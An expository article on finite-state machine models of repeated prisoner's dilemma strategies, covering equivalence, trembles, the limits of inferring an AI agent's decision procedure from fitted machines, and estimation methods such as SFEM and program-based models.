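# Finite-state machine models of AI agents' strategies in repeated games, and whether they can be recovered from logs of play

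## What is a finite-state strategy in a repeated game?

A finite-state strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that can be carried out by a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies the current move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Game theorists began using these machines in the 1980s, mainly to measure how complicated a strategy is. Researchers now also fit them to records of AI agents' play, hoping to get a small, readable diagram of how an agent decides. How well this works depends partly on which strategies such a diagram can represent and on how many different diagrams represent the same strategy.

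### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

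People played this game repeatedly from the beginning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, many times, and each sees what the other did after every round. A player can therefore base its next action on what happened before. A history is the list of both players' actions in all earlier rounds. For example, if C means cooperate, D means defect, and the agent's action is written first, then CC, CD, DC is a history in which only the partner defected in round two and only the agent defected in round three. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability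 for each action, after every possible history, including histories that will never occur.

That last requirement makes strategies enormous. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^t possible histories of t rounds, and a strategy needs an entry for each. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of deterministic strategies for a hundred rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. For games with no last round, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) notes that there is no straightforward way to describe an arbitrary strategy with a finite number of bits, and that a physical computer cannot in general simulate one perfectly. Anyone who wants to store or read a strategy therefore has to work with a smaller class.

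### The machine, and five examples

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a type known in computer science as a Moore machine. It has four parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- a starting state, q₀;
- an output function f, which assigns an action to each state;
- a transition function τ, which takes the current state and the partner's move and returns the next state.

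In round t, the machine is in state q and plays f(q). If the partner plays b, the machine moves to state τ(q, b) for round t + 1. The transition function does not need the agent's own move as an input, because the state already determines it.

Five machines are common in this literature. *Always cooperate* has one state, labelled C, and returns to it whatever the partner does. *Always defect* is the same with the label D. The other three each have two states, one labelled C and one labelled D, and start in C. *Tit-for-tat* moves to the C state after the partner cooperates and to the D state after the partner defects, whatever its current state. *Grim trigger* stays in C until the partner first defects, then moves to D and stays there. *Win-stay-lose-shift* (also known as Pavlov) stays in its current state if the partner cooperates and switches states if the partner defects. Its name comes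 from the payoffs. The agent gets 3 or 5 when the partner cooperates, and repeats its move. It gets 0 or 1 when the partner defects, and changes its move.

Here is how each of them plays against a partner whose six moves are set in advance.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | D | D | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 9 |
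| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | D | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 15 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | D | 14 |

Always defect scores highest only because this partner never reacts. Against a grim trigger partner, it would score 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each round after that. The last three rows are identical for the first three rounds, and it takes five rounds to tell all three apart.

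States can also be used to count rounds. Rubinstein describes a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for three rounds whatever the partner does, then goes back to cooperating. It needs at least four states, one for cooperation and one for each round of punishment.

The number of states a strategy needs depends on how the machine is drawn, which complicates comparisons between papers. Gaffney and colleagues attach actions to the arrows instead of the states, so the response depends on both the current state and the partner's latest move. Tit-for-tat then needs one state instead of two. All counts below use Rubinstein's convention, which attaches actions to states.

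### States are not the same thing as memory

The word "memory" can be confusing because papers use it in different senses. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* applies "finite-memory" to any strategy that a finite machine induces, whereas *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) uses the term only for players who recall a fixed number of past rounds. These are different classes of strategy, which matters when trying to recover a strategy from a log (the recorded sequence of an agent's moves and what it faced).

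The narrowest class is memory-one strategies, in which the action depends only on what both players did in the previous round. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) writes such a strategy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. The last four are (1, 0, 1, 0) for tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 0, 0) for grim trigger and (1, 0, 0, 1) for win-stay-lose-shift. When all five probabilities are 0 or 1, the strategy needs at most two states, because the state can be the agent's own last move.

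A wider class of strategies depends only on the outcomes of the last m rounds, for some fixed m. Every deterministic strategy in this class is a finite-state machine. In Neyman's construction, each state is a list of the last m outcomes, and each new outcome replaces the oldest. For the prisoner's dilemma this gives 4^m states, or 16 for two rounds and 64 for three. Often far fewer states are enough. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row, depends on the last two rounds but needs just three states, which track whether the opponent has just made zero, one, or at least two consecutive defections.

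The reverse does not hold, because some finite-state machines cannot be reproduced by a rule that looks only at a fixed number of the partner's most recent moves. Consider a machine that cooperates only while the partner has defected an even number of times. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and each defection by the partner switches it from one to the other. If the partner's last hundred moves were all C, those moves are not enough to determine the machine's next action. It will play C if the partner never defected before them, and D if the partner defected once, in round one. The same problem arises with any longer fixed window. Grim trigger cannot be reproduced by such a rule either, for the same reason.

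That two-state machine is identical to win-stay-lose-shift, which was described earlier as a memory-one strategy. Both descriptions are right, because the literature defines bounded recall in two ways. Neyman records both definitions, one in which the agent recalls only its opponents' actions and one in which it recalls everyone's. Under the second, a single round is enough, because the agent's own last move shows whether the count was even or odd. This definition is more natural for a log, which contains both sides of the play. Axelrod's *Strategy Archetypes*, a documentation page for a Python library of repeated-game strategies, has a similar case. A machine that defects forever after two defections in a row needs a memory of only two rounds, because if its own last move was a D, it doesn't need to check anything else.

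Gaffney and colleagues give an example of a machine for which no fixed number of recent rounds is always enough to predict the next move, even when the record includes the machine's own moves. In Rubinstein's convention it has three states, here called lenient, strict and punishing. The machine starts in lenient, where it cooperates. If the partner cooperates, it moves to strict, and if the partner defects, it stays in lenient and does not punish. In strict it also cooperates, but a cooperation by the partner moves it back to lenient and a defection moves it to punishing. In punishing it defects until the partner cooperates, and then returns to lenient. During a long spell of mutual cooperation, the machine alternates between lenient and strict while the log shows only CC in every round. Whether it will punish the next defection depends on whether the spell has lasted an odd or an even number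 of rounds, and an observer who can see only the last n rounds of the spell cannot tell.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gives a more natural example, in which a player forgives a partner who defects in a later round as soon as the partner cooperates again, but never forgives a partner who defected in the first round. The only old fact the player must remember is whether the partner defected in the first round, but a memory limited to a fixed number of recent rounds eventually loses it. Ben-Porath explains that a player with bounded recall uses only recent information, while a machine allows some choice of what to keep. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that a strategy such as contrite tit-for-tat takes the whole history as its input, but that a player can sometimes replace that history with an extra variable, such as each player's current standing, and a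 rule for updating it.

Gaffney and colleagues also give a procedure for determining how many recent moves are needed to predict a given machine's play. It searches for pairs of different states that the same run of recent moves could have led to and that respond differently to what comes next. If such a pair can persist through an endlessly repeated sequence of moves, as the lenient and strict states do under mutual cooperation, no finite number of recent moves is enough. For a machine with S states, the procedure settles the question within about S² steps.

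### When two machines are one strategy

Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they choose the same action after every possible sequence of partner moves, even if their diagrams look different. Consider a machine with two cooperating states, C₁ and C₂, and one defecting state. It starts in C₁. When the partner cooperates, the machine moves from C₁ to C₂, from C₂ to C₁, or from the defecting state to C₁. When the partner defects, it always goes to the defecting state. This machine behaves exactly like tit-for-tat, which needs only two states, so it would be a mistake to interpret C₁ and C₂ as two moods of cooperation.

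We can show this with a mechanical test. We first group the states by the action they play, which gives {C₁, C₂} and {D}. We then check whether each partner move sends all the members of a group to the same group. If the partner cooperates, C₁ and C₂ both lead to the cooperating group, and if the partner defects, both lead to the defecting group, so they can be merged. In the lenient–strict–punishing machine, the lenient and strict states also start in one group because both cooperate. But if the partner defects, the lenient state leads to a cooperating state and the strict state leads to a defecting one, so the group splits and all three states are necessary.

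After the merging, removing any states the machine can never reach leaves the minimal machine. After any history, the strategy gives the agent a rule for the rest of the game, called a continuation. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, point out that tit-for-tat players continue identically after (CC, CC) and after (DC, CD, CC), so both histories can go into one class, and these classes are the machine's states. Neyman states the general result that the smallest machine that plays a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has different continuations, counting only those that can arise when the agent follows it.

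The same count shows which strategies no finite machine can play. Go-by-majority cooperates if the partner has cooperated at least half the time so far. If the partner's cooperations outnumber the defections by ten, it takes eleven straight defections to make the agent defect; if they outnumber them by a thousand, it takes a thousand and one. Each size of lead gives a different continuation, and there are infinitely many possible leads, so no finite machine can play go-by-majority, even though the rule fits in one short sentence.

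Equivalence also reduces the number of distinct memory-one strategies. There are 32 deterministic memory-one tables (two opening moves, times two responses to each of four outcomes) but only 26 different ways of playing, because some tables differ only in entries that are never used. A strategy that opens with C and cooperates after both CC and CD will never reach DC or DD unless it makes an error, so four different tables are equivalent to always cooperate. Machines that are not equivalent can also leave identical logs if the partner never makes the moves that would distinguish them, which is a more serious obstacle to recovering a strategy from play.

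### Slips and random choices

A tremble is an action that departs from what the strategy prescribes, and it occurs with a small fixed probability. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) defines trembles for a game with three actions, where a player carries out the intended action with probability 1 − ε and each of the other two with probability ε/2. In the prisoner's dilemma there is only one action other than the intended one, so every 1 in a memory-one table becomes 1 − ε and every 0 becomes ε. Trembles thus make a deterministic rule random, so a single move in a log that differs from what a machine prescribes no longer rules that machine out.

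Trembles also separate descriptions that were interchangeable without them. Suppose two agents play win-stay-lose-shift against each other, cooperation is under way, and agent A plays D by accident. If the rule is the memory-one table, A looks back at DC, a win, and stays with D, while B looks back at CD, a loss, and shifts to D. Both then look back at DD and return to cooperation, after two spoiled rounds. If instead A runs the even-or-odd machine, whose arrows read only the partner's moves, the accident leaves no trace in A's state. A goes back to C while B defects, both defect in the round after that, and cooperation resumes after three spoiled rounds. Neyman's term for a machine whose arrows read both players' moves is a full automaton. He notes that for deterministic play it adds nothing, since an ordinary machine of the same size does the same job, but that it does make a difference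 to what a strategy prescribes after the player's own deviations. (Two tit-for-tat players come off worse under either reading. One slip sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until the next slip.)

Randomness can also be deliberate. A machine with random actions gives each state its own probability of cooperating, say 0.7 in one state and 0.2 in another, whereas trembles add the same small error rate in every state. Because the state no longer determines the move, the arrows may have to depend on the agent's own action too, and a fully general memory-one strategy takes up to five states, one for the opening and one for each outcome. Neyman describes another variant, with fixed actions and random arrows. Any machine with random actions has an equivalent of this kind, with at most twice as many states in the prisoner's dilemma. Two diagrams can therefore represent exactly the same behaviour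 even though one has random actions and the other has random arrows.

### Why economists started counting states

Economists took up finite automata to model bounded rationality, not to describe observed play. Real decision makers have limited capacity, and the number of states in the smallest machine that can play a strategy gave a definite measure of how much capacity that strategy uses. Ben-Porath credits Robert Aumann with proposing finite automata as a way to tell simple strategies from complicated ones, and Neyman and Rubinstein with the first two studies, done independently.

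Neyman's 1985 result concerns games with a known last round, where standard theory predicts defection throughout. He showed that near-full cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of states in the players' machines is limited. The limit can be as large as any fixed power of the number of rounds, provided the game is long enough. Rubinstein instead reduced a player's payoff very slightly for each state its machine maintains, and found that full cooperation cannot be a solution of the infinitely repeated game in his model. Two grim trigger machines that meet will cooperate forever and never enter their punishing states, so each player can gain slightly by deleting that state. But deleting it removes the threat that sustained cooperation. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein extended the analysis in 1988 and found, among other things, that both players' machines must have the same number of states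 in equilibrium.

Rubinstein wrote that there is "an artificial element" in describing a player's behaviour as a machine, and called his own measure of complexity naive. He meant it to reflect the effort of operating a rule, not of finding it. Ben-Porath likewise distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of the process that selects it. An agent could reason elaborately and settle on a strategy as simple as tit-for-tat.

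*Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) shows that finite automata can approximate subgame-perfect equilibria in repeated games with discounting, where a payoff t rounds away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing after any history. As Burkov and Chaib-draa state the theorem, for any such equilibrium and any margin ε above zero, some finite automaton gives every player a payoff within ε of the original, and after any history no player could gain more than ε by departing from it. This could be misread as a guarantee that finite machines can approximate any strategy, including those behind the logs to which machines are fitted, but the theorem is only about equilibria.

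The theorem guarantees that the automaton's payoffs are close to those of the strategies it approximates, but not that it takes the same actions. With discounting, the actions can differ greatly with little effect on payoffs. At γ = 0.9, the rounds after the fiftieth carry about 0.5% of the total weight, so two strategies that agree for fifty rounds and never again can still have nearly equal value. The theorem also applies only to equilibria, which an AI agent's play need not be part of, and the finite machine it guarantees may not be small. Ben-Porath adds that Kalai and Stanford do not let players choose their machines at random, which excludes most zero-sum games. The five machines above show how little payoffs reveal about rules. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points a round, and so do two grim trigger players until the first defection.

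## What would a fitted machine tell us about an AI agent?

If a researcher fits a two-state machine to the log of an AI agent's play and gets tit-for-tat, the statement "the agent plays tit-for-tat" could mean any of three things, each of which requires very different evidence.

The weakest claim we could make from a fitted machine is that it usually predicts the agent's next move correctly in games like those in the log. A stronger claim is that the machine and the agent choose the same action after every possible history, including histories nobody has observed. The strongest claim is that something inside the agent passes through the machine's states one after another, and that the agent punishes because it has moved into the punishing state. Anyone who presents a fitted diagram as a picture of how the agent decides is making this strongest claim, perhaps without meaning to.

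### What evidence each claim needs

Prediction is the easiest to test. The researcher fits the machine to some of the games, uses it to predict the agent's moves in the rest, and measures how often it is right. That score needs a baseline, because if the agent cooperated in 95% of rounds, a machine that always cooperates will also score 95%. Even a high score may not carry over to new kinds of partner. If the agent and its partners cooperated in every round of the log, then tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate all predict the agent perfectly, but they would play differently against a partner that sometimes defected.

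A log alone cannot establish that a fitted machine is equivalent to the agent. An agent could play tit-for-tat for a thousand rounds and defect from then on, and no shorter game would reveal the difference. If the agent is deterministic, one move that the machine gets wrong is enough to refute equivalence. To support equivalence, the researcher has to add an assumption, usually a limit on how many states the agent's own machine could have, and then choose partner moves that would distinguish the fitted machine from any machine within that limit that behaves differently. If the agent makes random errors or randomises deliberately, equivalence is a claim about the probability of each action after each history.

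Even if a fitted machine always made the same moves as the agent, the agent might compute them differently. Running a machine state by state over T rounds takes T steps, one after another, whereas a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce any finite-state machine's computation on a sequence of length T with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with T. For a wide range of machines, the number need not grow at all. The transformers they trained in the standard way learned shortcuts of this kind.

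A network could, for example, use a shortcut to play win-stay-lose-shift, the even-or-odd machine. It could count all the partner's defections at once and check whether the total is even. It would then make the same moves as the machine without working out each round's state from the previous one.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on such a task and examined how they solved it. The models had to track the order of three or five objects through sequences of 100 reshufflings. The problem of simulating a finite-state machine can be turned into the five-object version. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then narrowed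 down the rest by similar combining. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the order one reshuffling at a time. In some cases, models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different methods.

Their main test was to overwrite part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input and see whether the answer changed. They point out that such a test can rule a method out but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the method they describe. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on. Beyond that length accuracy fell steeply, and the models with the even-or-odd shortcut generally failed sooner. The procedure therefore matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it affects when an agent will start to behave differently from the fitted machine in games longer than any tested. These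 were small models solving a puzzle, not playing a repeated game, but their matching behaviour did not imply a matching procedure, and there is no obvious reason why it would in a game.

### What a reader can compute from a machine

For many purposes, it is enough for the machine to make the same moves as the agent. A partner deciding how to play against the agent does not need to know how it chooses its moves. The machine also makes it possible to answer questions that the logs alone do not settle.

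One such question is how two agents will do against each other. Take win-stay-lose-shift and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with D.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, opening with D | D | C | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Points to tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Points to win-stay-lose-shift | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In round four, both machines are back in the states they were in in round one, so the same three rounds repeat forever and each player averages 2 points a round. Any two deterministic machines must end up in a cycle, because if one has m states and the other n, there are only m × n pairs of states, and play has to return to an earlier pair within that many rounds. Here, three of the four pairs form the cycle in the table. The fourth, with both machines in C, leads back to itself, so both players would have earned 3 points a round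 forever if tit-for-tat had opened with C.

A tremble by either player during mutual cooperation starts the three-round cycle, and only two of the six possible single trembles in the cycle restore cooperation. We can use the probabilities of moving between pairs of states to calculate how often each pair occurs in the long run. At any tremble rate above zero, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four pairs, so they average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. But with a tremble rate of one in a thousand, about 80% of 100-round logs of this pairing (with the C opening) would contain no trembles and would show 3 points in every round. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* uses the same method in general. It treats the pair of states as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and derives every quantity of interest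 from the transition probabilities.

A partner can also use the machine to work out how best to respond. If the agent follows a fixed machine, the partner faces an ordinary decision problem in which only the machine's current state matters. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) solves this problem for tit-for-tat with a discount factor γ of 0.6. Let V(C) be the most the partner can earn from now on when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and V(D) the most it can earn when tit-for-tat is about to defect. In each line below, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect.

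- V(C) = the larger of 3 + 0.6·V(C) and 5 + 0.6·V(D)
- V(D) = the larger of 0 + 0.6·V(C) and 1 + 0.6·V(D)

The solution is V(C) = 7.8125 and V(D) = 4.6875. The partner should defect when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperate when it is about to defect, alternating forever. Always cooperating would yield 7.5 and always defecting 6.5. Always cooperating becomes a best response only when γ reaches 2/3.

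The threshold against grim trigger is 1/2, so the partner should cooperate at γ = 0.6. A partner who mistook grim trigger for tit-for-tat and alternated would get about 5.56 instead of 7.5. But the two agents leave identical logs as long as the partner cooperates, so both machines would predict those logs perfectly. Garrido-Merchán similarly points out that the scores in a log depend on both players, and that finding out what one policy is worth against an opponent who responds as well as possible means solving a decision problem, "not reading a log".

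The third use is checking properties. "Never defects first" is a claim about infinitely many histories, but for a deterministic machine a reader can check it by tracing one path through the diagram. The path begins at the starting state and follows only the arrows for a cooperating partner. If it returns to a state already visited without passing through one labelled D, the machine never defects first. Tit-for-tat and the lenient–strict–punishing machine both pass. A machine that cooperates for four rounds and then defects fails at its fifth state, although a log of four-round games would not show the defection. Forgiveness is just as easy to check, because an unforgiving machine, such as grim trigger, has a defecting state from which no sequence of partner moves leads back to cooperation.

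These results describe the machine, and they carry over to the agent only if both make the same moves after the histories used in the calculation. For "never defects first", these are the histories in which the partner always cooperates. For a pairing without trembles, they all belong to a single line of play. Calculating a best response requires agreement on far more histories, because it compares what would happen after every move the partner might make. It also requires that the agent's rule not change. Garrido-Merchán notes that the method degrades gracefully when the true rule lies outside the class of machines considered, but catastrophically when the other player is still learning.

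### Can people build and read these machines?

In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) asked people to fit machines by hand. They gave 46 participants nine records of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. For each record, participants used states and arrows on a screen to draw the machine they thought had most likely produced one player's moves. They could test it against the record as often as they liked. The software allowed at most five states, because a machine with ten can reproduce any ten-round record just by playing it back. Participants earned $2 for each round their machine got right in one randomly chosen record, plus $5 if the machine exactly matched somebody else's.

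The design used seven known strategies. When only one of them fitted a record, 40 people found always cooperate and 39 found always defect. The strategies that need more than one state were harder to find: 23 people found tit-for-tat, 24 found the version that opens by defecting, and 17 found a strategy that cooperates three times and then defects forever.

Some records fitted several of the seven machines. When a record fitted both grim trigger and a machine that cooperates exactly four times, 23 people drew grim trigger and 4 drew the counting machine. When tit-for-tat also fitted, 21 drew grim trigger, 11 drew tit-for-tat and 1 drew the counting machine. When only grim trigger and tit-for-tat fitted, 18 drew grim trigger and 12 drew tit-for-tat, a gap that could easily be chance. Cusson and Engle-Warnick conclude that people tend to infer punishment, particularly harsh punishment. That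 may be right, but grim trigger has two states and counting to four takes five, the most the software allowed, so a preference for small machines would produce much the same result. The $5 bonus also favoured whichever answer participants expected others to give.

Machines outside the seven strategies were mostly too complicated. With redundant states removed, they averaged between 2.7 and 4 states depending on the record, although one or two states were enough for most records. The largest came from a record with one deliberate error, which tit-for-tat and grim trigger each fitted in nine rounds out of ten. Only 13 people accepted the one mismatch and drew either of those strategies, and many of the others seem to have added states to explain the error. The machines outside the seven also tended to answer defection with cooperation more often than cooperation with defection, which Cusson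 and Engle-Warnick connect to people being generally pro-social. In seven of the nine records, though, these forgiving transitions were rarer than in a comparison set of 87,000 random machines.

A machine with few states can still be hard for people to understand. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed people twelve inputs and the outputs that a hidden two- or three-state machine gave, then asked them to predict twelve more outputs and describe the rule in words. The task used letters and involved no game, but two of the machines have the shapes of tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. For the tit-for-tat shape, 64% of participants predicted correctly and 56% could explain the rule, compared with 22% and 19% for the win-stay-lose-shift shape. Both machines have two states and four arrows, but the tit-for-tat rule needs only the last input, while the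 other needs both the last input and the last output. Across all eight machines, people succeeded 41% of the time, and the number of states did not predict difficulty well. When several machines fitted the data, people who settled on one chose the machine that required the least information processing more than two thirds of the time.

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) had people carry out rules of this type and found that how a rule is represented affects how burdensome they find it. Reading a finished diagram is a different task from inferring or executing one, and presumably easier. Still, it would help readers if a published win-stay-lose-shift machine came with a sentence such as "it changes its move whenever the partner defects".

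### Short programs as an alternative

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents agents as short Python programs. In its method, called ROTE, a language model writes about 30 programs that might explain an agent's observed behaviour. Each program's initial weight is the probability that the language model gave to its text. ROTE then multiplies the weight by 1 − ε for every observed action that the program predicts correctly, and by ε divided by the number of other actions for every one it gets wrong. With six actions and ε = 0.1, for example, a correct prediction multiplies the weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. ROTE replaces programs that predict nothing correctly with new ones, and the remaining programs predict the next action by a weighted vote.

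The instructions require the language model to make the strong assumption that the agent moves deterministically between a finite number of internal states and acts deterministically in each, even if the real agent plans ahead or acts at random. Actions that don't fit this assumption are treated as errors occurring at rate ε, like trembles in a repeated game.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of agent, none of which played a matrix game. The first were ten finite-state machines, written by the researchers, that patrolled a grid or moved coloured blocks around it. The second were people recruited to act out the same ten scripts. The third were language-model agents that did chores in a simulated house. The table compares ROTE with asking a language model for the next action, using the best result for each method.

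| Agents | What the method predicted | ROTE | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written machines | Next ten actions (six options each) | 52% | 34% |
| People following the scripts | Next ten actions (six options each) | 33% | 18% |
| Language-model agents | Next tool (19 options) | 54% | 33% |

People who tried to predict the hand-written machines did not do significantly better than ROTE. These prediction results fall well short of showing that the programs were equivalent to the agents. The hand-written agents were finite-state machines, so an equivalent program would have predicted nearly every action correctly. The average accuracy was 52%, so many of the programs were not equivalent to the agents they modeled.

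Requiring programs to take the form of an explicit state machine made little difference for the scripted agents. For the household agents, it lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% with the language model that had done best, and Jha and colleagues conclude that a strict machine suits such agents badly. Accuracy with another of their language models improved from 44% to 51%, though with wide margins of error, so their conclusion is less certain.

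The single most probable program predicted about as well as a vote among 30, so a reader can look at just that one without losing much accuracy. But the names in a program can mislead. One published example, for an agent in the grid world, has states called IDLE, MOVE and INTERACT, which look like phases of a decision. The code returns to IDLE before the end of every step, so the states carry no information from one step to the next, and by the test of behavioural equivalence they are a single state. (The program also picks among the open moves at random, despite the instruction to be deterministic.) The language model chose the names, so they are not evidence about what goes on inside the agent.

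Programs can express more strategies than finite-state machines can. For example, no finite machine can play go-by-majority, but a few lines of Python can do it by keeping a running tally. However, no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, or whether a given program ever defects first. For a machine, both questions can be answered by tracing its transitions. A program with a fixed, finite memory can always be turned into a machine and checked that way, but ten yes-or-no variables are enough to give the machine 1,024 states.

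## How is a machine fitted to a log of play?

All the methods for fitting a machine to a log use the same calculation. A program puts a candidate machine in its starting state and runs it through the log. In each round, the program compares the machine's move with the agent's, counts a match or a mismatch, and uses the recorded moves to work out the machine's next state. The methods differ in which machines they try and in how many extra mismatches they allow in exchange for a simpler machine.

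Take a log of 20 rounds in which the partner defects four times before the last round. The agent answers three of those defections by defecting in the next round, ignores the fourth, and cooperates the rest of the time. Tit-for-tat matches 19 of the agent's moves and always cooperate matches 17. If we assume that the agent follows a machine but trembles with probability e in each round, the probability of the agent's moves under that machine is

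(1 − e)^matches × e^mismatches

This is the machine's likelihood. At e = 0.05, it is about 0.019 for tit-for-tat and 0.00005 for always cooperate. Each mismatch in place of a match divides the likelihood by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Tit-for-tat has two fewer mismatches, so its likelihood is 19² = 361 times as high.

That factor depends heavily on the tremble rate. At e = 0.2, a mismatch lowers a machine's likelihood by only a factor of 4, so the ratio falls to 16. If each machine instead has the tremble rate that suits it best, 1 in 20 for tit-for-tat and 3 in 20 for always cooperate, the ratio is about 89. Tit-for-tat fits better in all three cases, but a researcher who sets e too low for an erratic agent will be far too confident in the better-fitting machine.

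### Choosing from a list

Experimental economists usually start from a fixed list of strategies and estimate what share of players uses each one. Their standard tool is the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which looks for the shares and the tremble rate that maximise

Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ share(k) × (1 − e)^matches(i,k) × e^mismatches(i,k) ]

Here matches(i,k) is the number of player i's moves, across all their games, that strategy k predicts correctly. Nobody knows which strategy each player uses, so the inner sum averages the likelihood over every strategy on the list, weighting each by its share. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these averages for all the players.

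One way to find the maximum is to start with equal shares and a guess for e, and calculate how probable each strategy is for each player. The average of these probabilities over all players gives the new shares, and the expected proportion of mismatches gives the new e. A program repeats the calculation with the new values until they stop changing. Free software for the statistical language R does this. The user describes each candidate as a table of states and arrows, and the software can estimate the shares, the tremble rates and a separate probability of cooperating in each state. It does not estimate the arrows, so it cannot find a machine that the user has not described.

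The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced SFEM in a 2011 paper, according to *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023). Economists had already used mixtures of player types to study other games, and Dal Bó and Fréchette made each type a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their six strategies were the five machines described earlier and one that punishes a defection for two rounds and then forgives.

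The shares describe a population. With only one player, the formula has a single term, which is largest when the best-matching strategy has a share of 100%, however narrowly it beat the others. To classify one player, we have to combine that player's likelihoods with shares estimated from the whole population. If 90% of a population always cooperates and 10% plays tit-for-tat, the odds that the agent in the 20-round log is playing tit-for-tat are 361 × 0.1/0.9, or about 40 to 1.

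This matters for AI agents because the "players" are often many runs of one model, as in some studies that have applied SFEM to language models. If tit-for-tat has a 60% share, the shares alone don't show whether the model settles on tit-for-tat in six runs out of ten, or follows one rule that isn't on the list in every run and tit-for-tat happens to be the closest match in six out of ten.

The estimates also depend on which strategies are on the list. Romero and Rosokha give the example of two research teams that analysed the same treatment from the 2011 experiments. One team used a list of deterministic strategies and estimated that 55% of people played tit-for-tat. The other allowed random strategies and estimated that 90% played semi-grim, which cooperates after CC, defects after DD, and cooperates with the same intermediate probability after CD or DC. Unlike tit-for-tat, semi-grim responds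 the same way whether the player was exploited or exploited the partner, so the two estimates describe very different behaviour.

### Checking the estimates against known strategies

Romero and Rosokha could test such estimates because they had people write their strategies down. In their main experiment, 124 participants each played 60 repeated games, with a 95% chance after each round that the game would continue. In the first ten games, participants chose their moves directly. Then they wrote rules that gave the probability of cooperating, as a whole percentage, in the first round and after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. This allowed 101⁵ strategies, or about ten billion. In the last 40 games the rules played automatically, and participants could revise them only at the halfway point.

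In the final 20 games, 67% of participants had rules with some randomness that could affect play. Another 30% had written exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. Many of the random rules were noisy versions of these three. A typical noisy tit-for-tat cooperated 95% of the time after CC, 60% after DC, 25% after CD and 10% after DD.

Romero and Rosokha then ran the estimation methods on the moves alone. SFEM, with a list of 20 deterministic strategies, correctly identified tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect as the most common. But it overestimated tit-for-tat, apparently because it counted the blurred versions as tit-for-tat too. We should expect this, because the method can only account for a player who cooperates 25% of the time after CD by treating the cooperation as a tremble.

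The list that included semi-grim did worse. It had six types of memory-one strategy, most of them with an adjustable probability, and semi-grim got the largest share, 35%, although nobody had written it. Even with a tolerance of 25 percentage points on each of semi-grim's requirements, only 10 of the 124 rules came close to it without also coming close to grim trigger. Semi-grim did so well because about 80% of moves came after CC or DD, where it makes the same predictions as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The other 20% came after CD or DC, where its adjustable probability could be set to fit whatever people had done. The method also ignored the first round, so semi-grim could fit players who opened with either move.

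Removing two of the six candidate types under a standard statistical criterion also changed what a third type, a generalised grim trigger, represented. Its estimated chance of cooperating after anything other than CC fell from 24% to 2.5%. Before the change, it best matched fairly random players; afterwards, it best matched players close to grim trigger or always defect. Only two participants were assigned to it both before and after. A label such as "generalised grim" therefore means little without the fitted probabilities.

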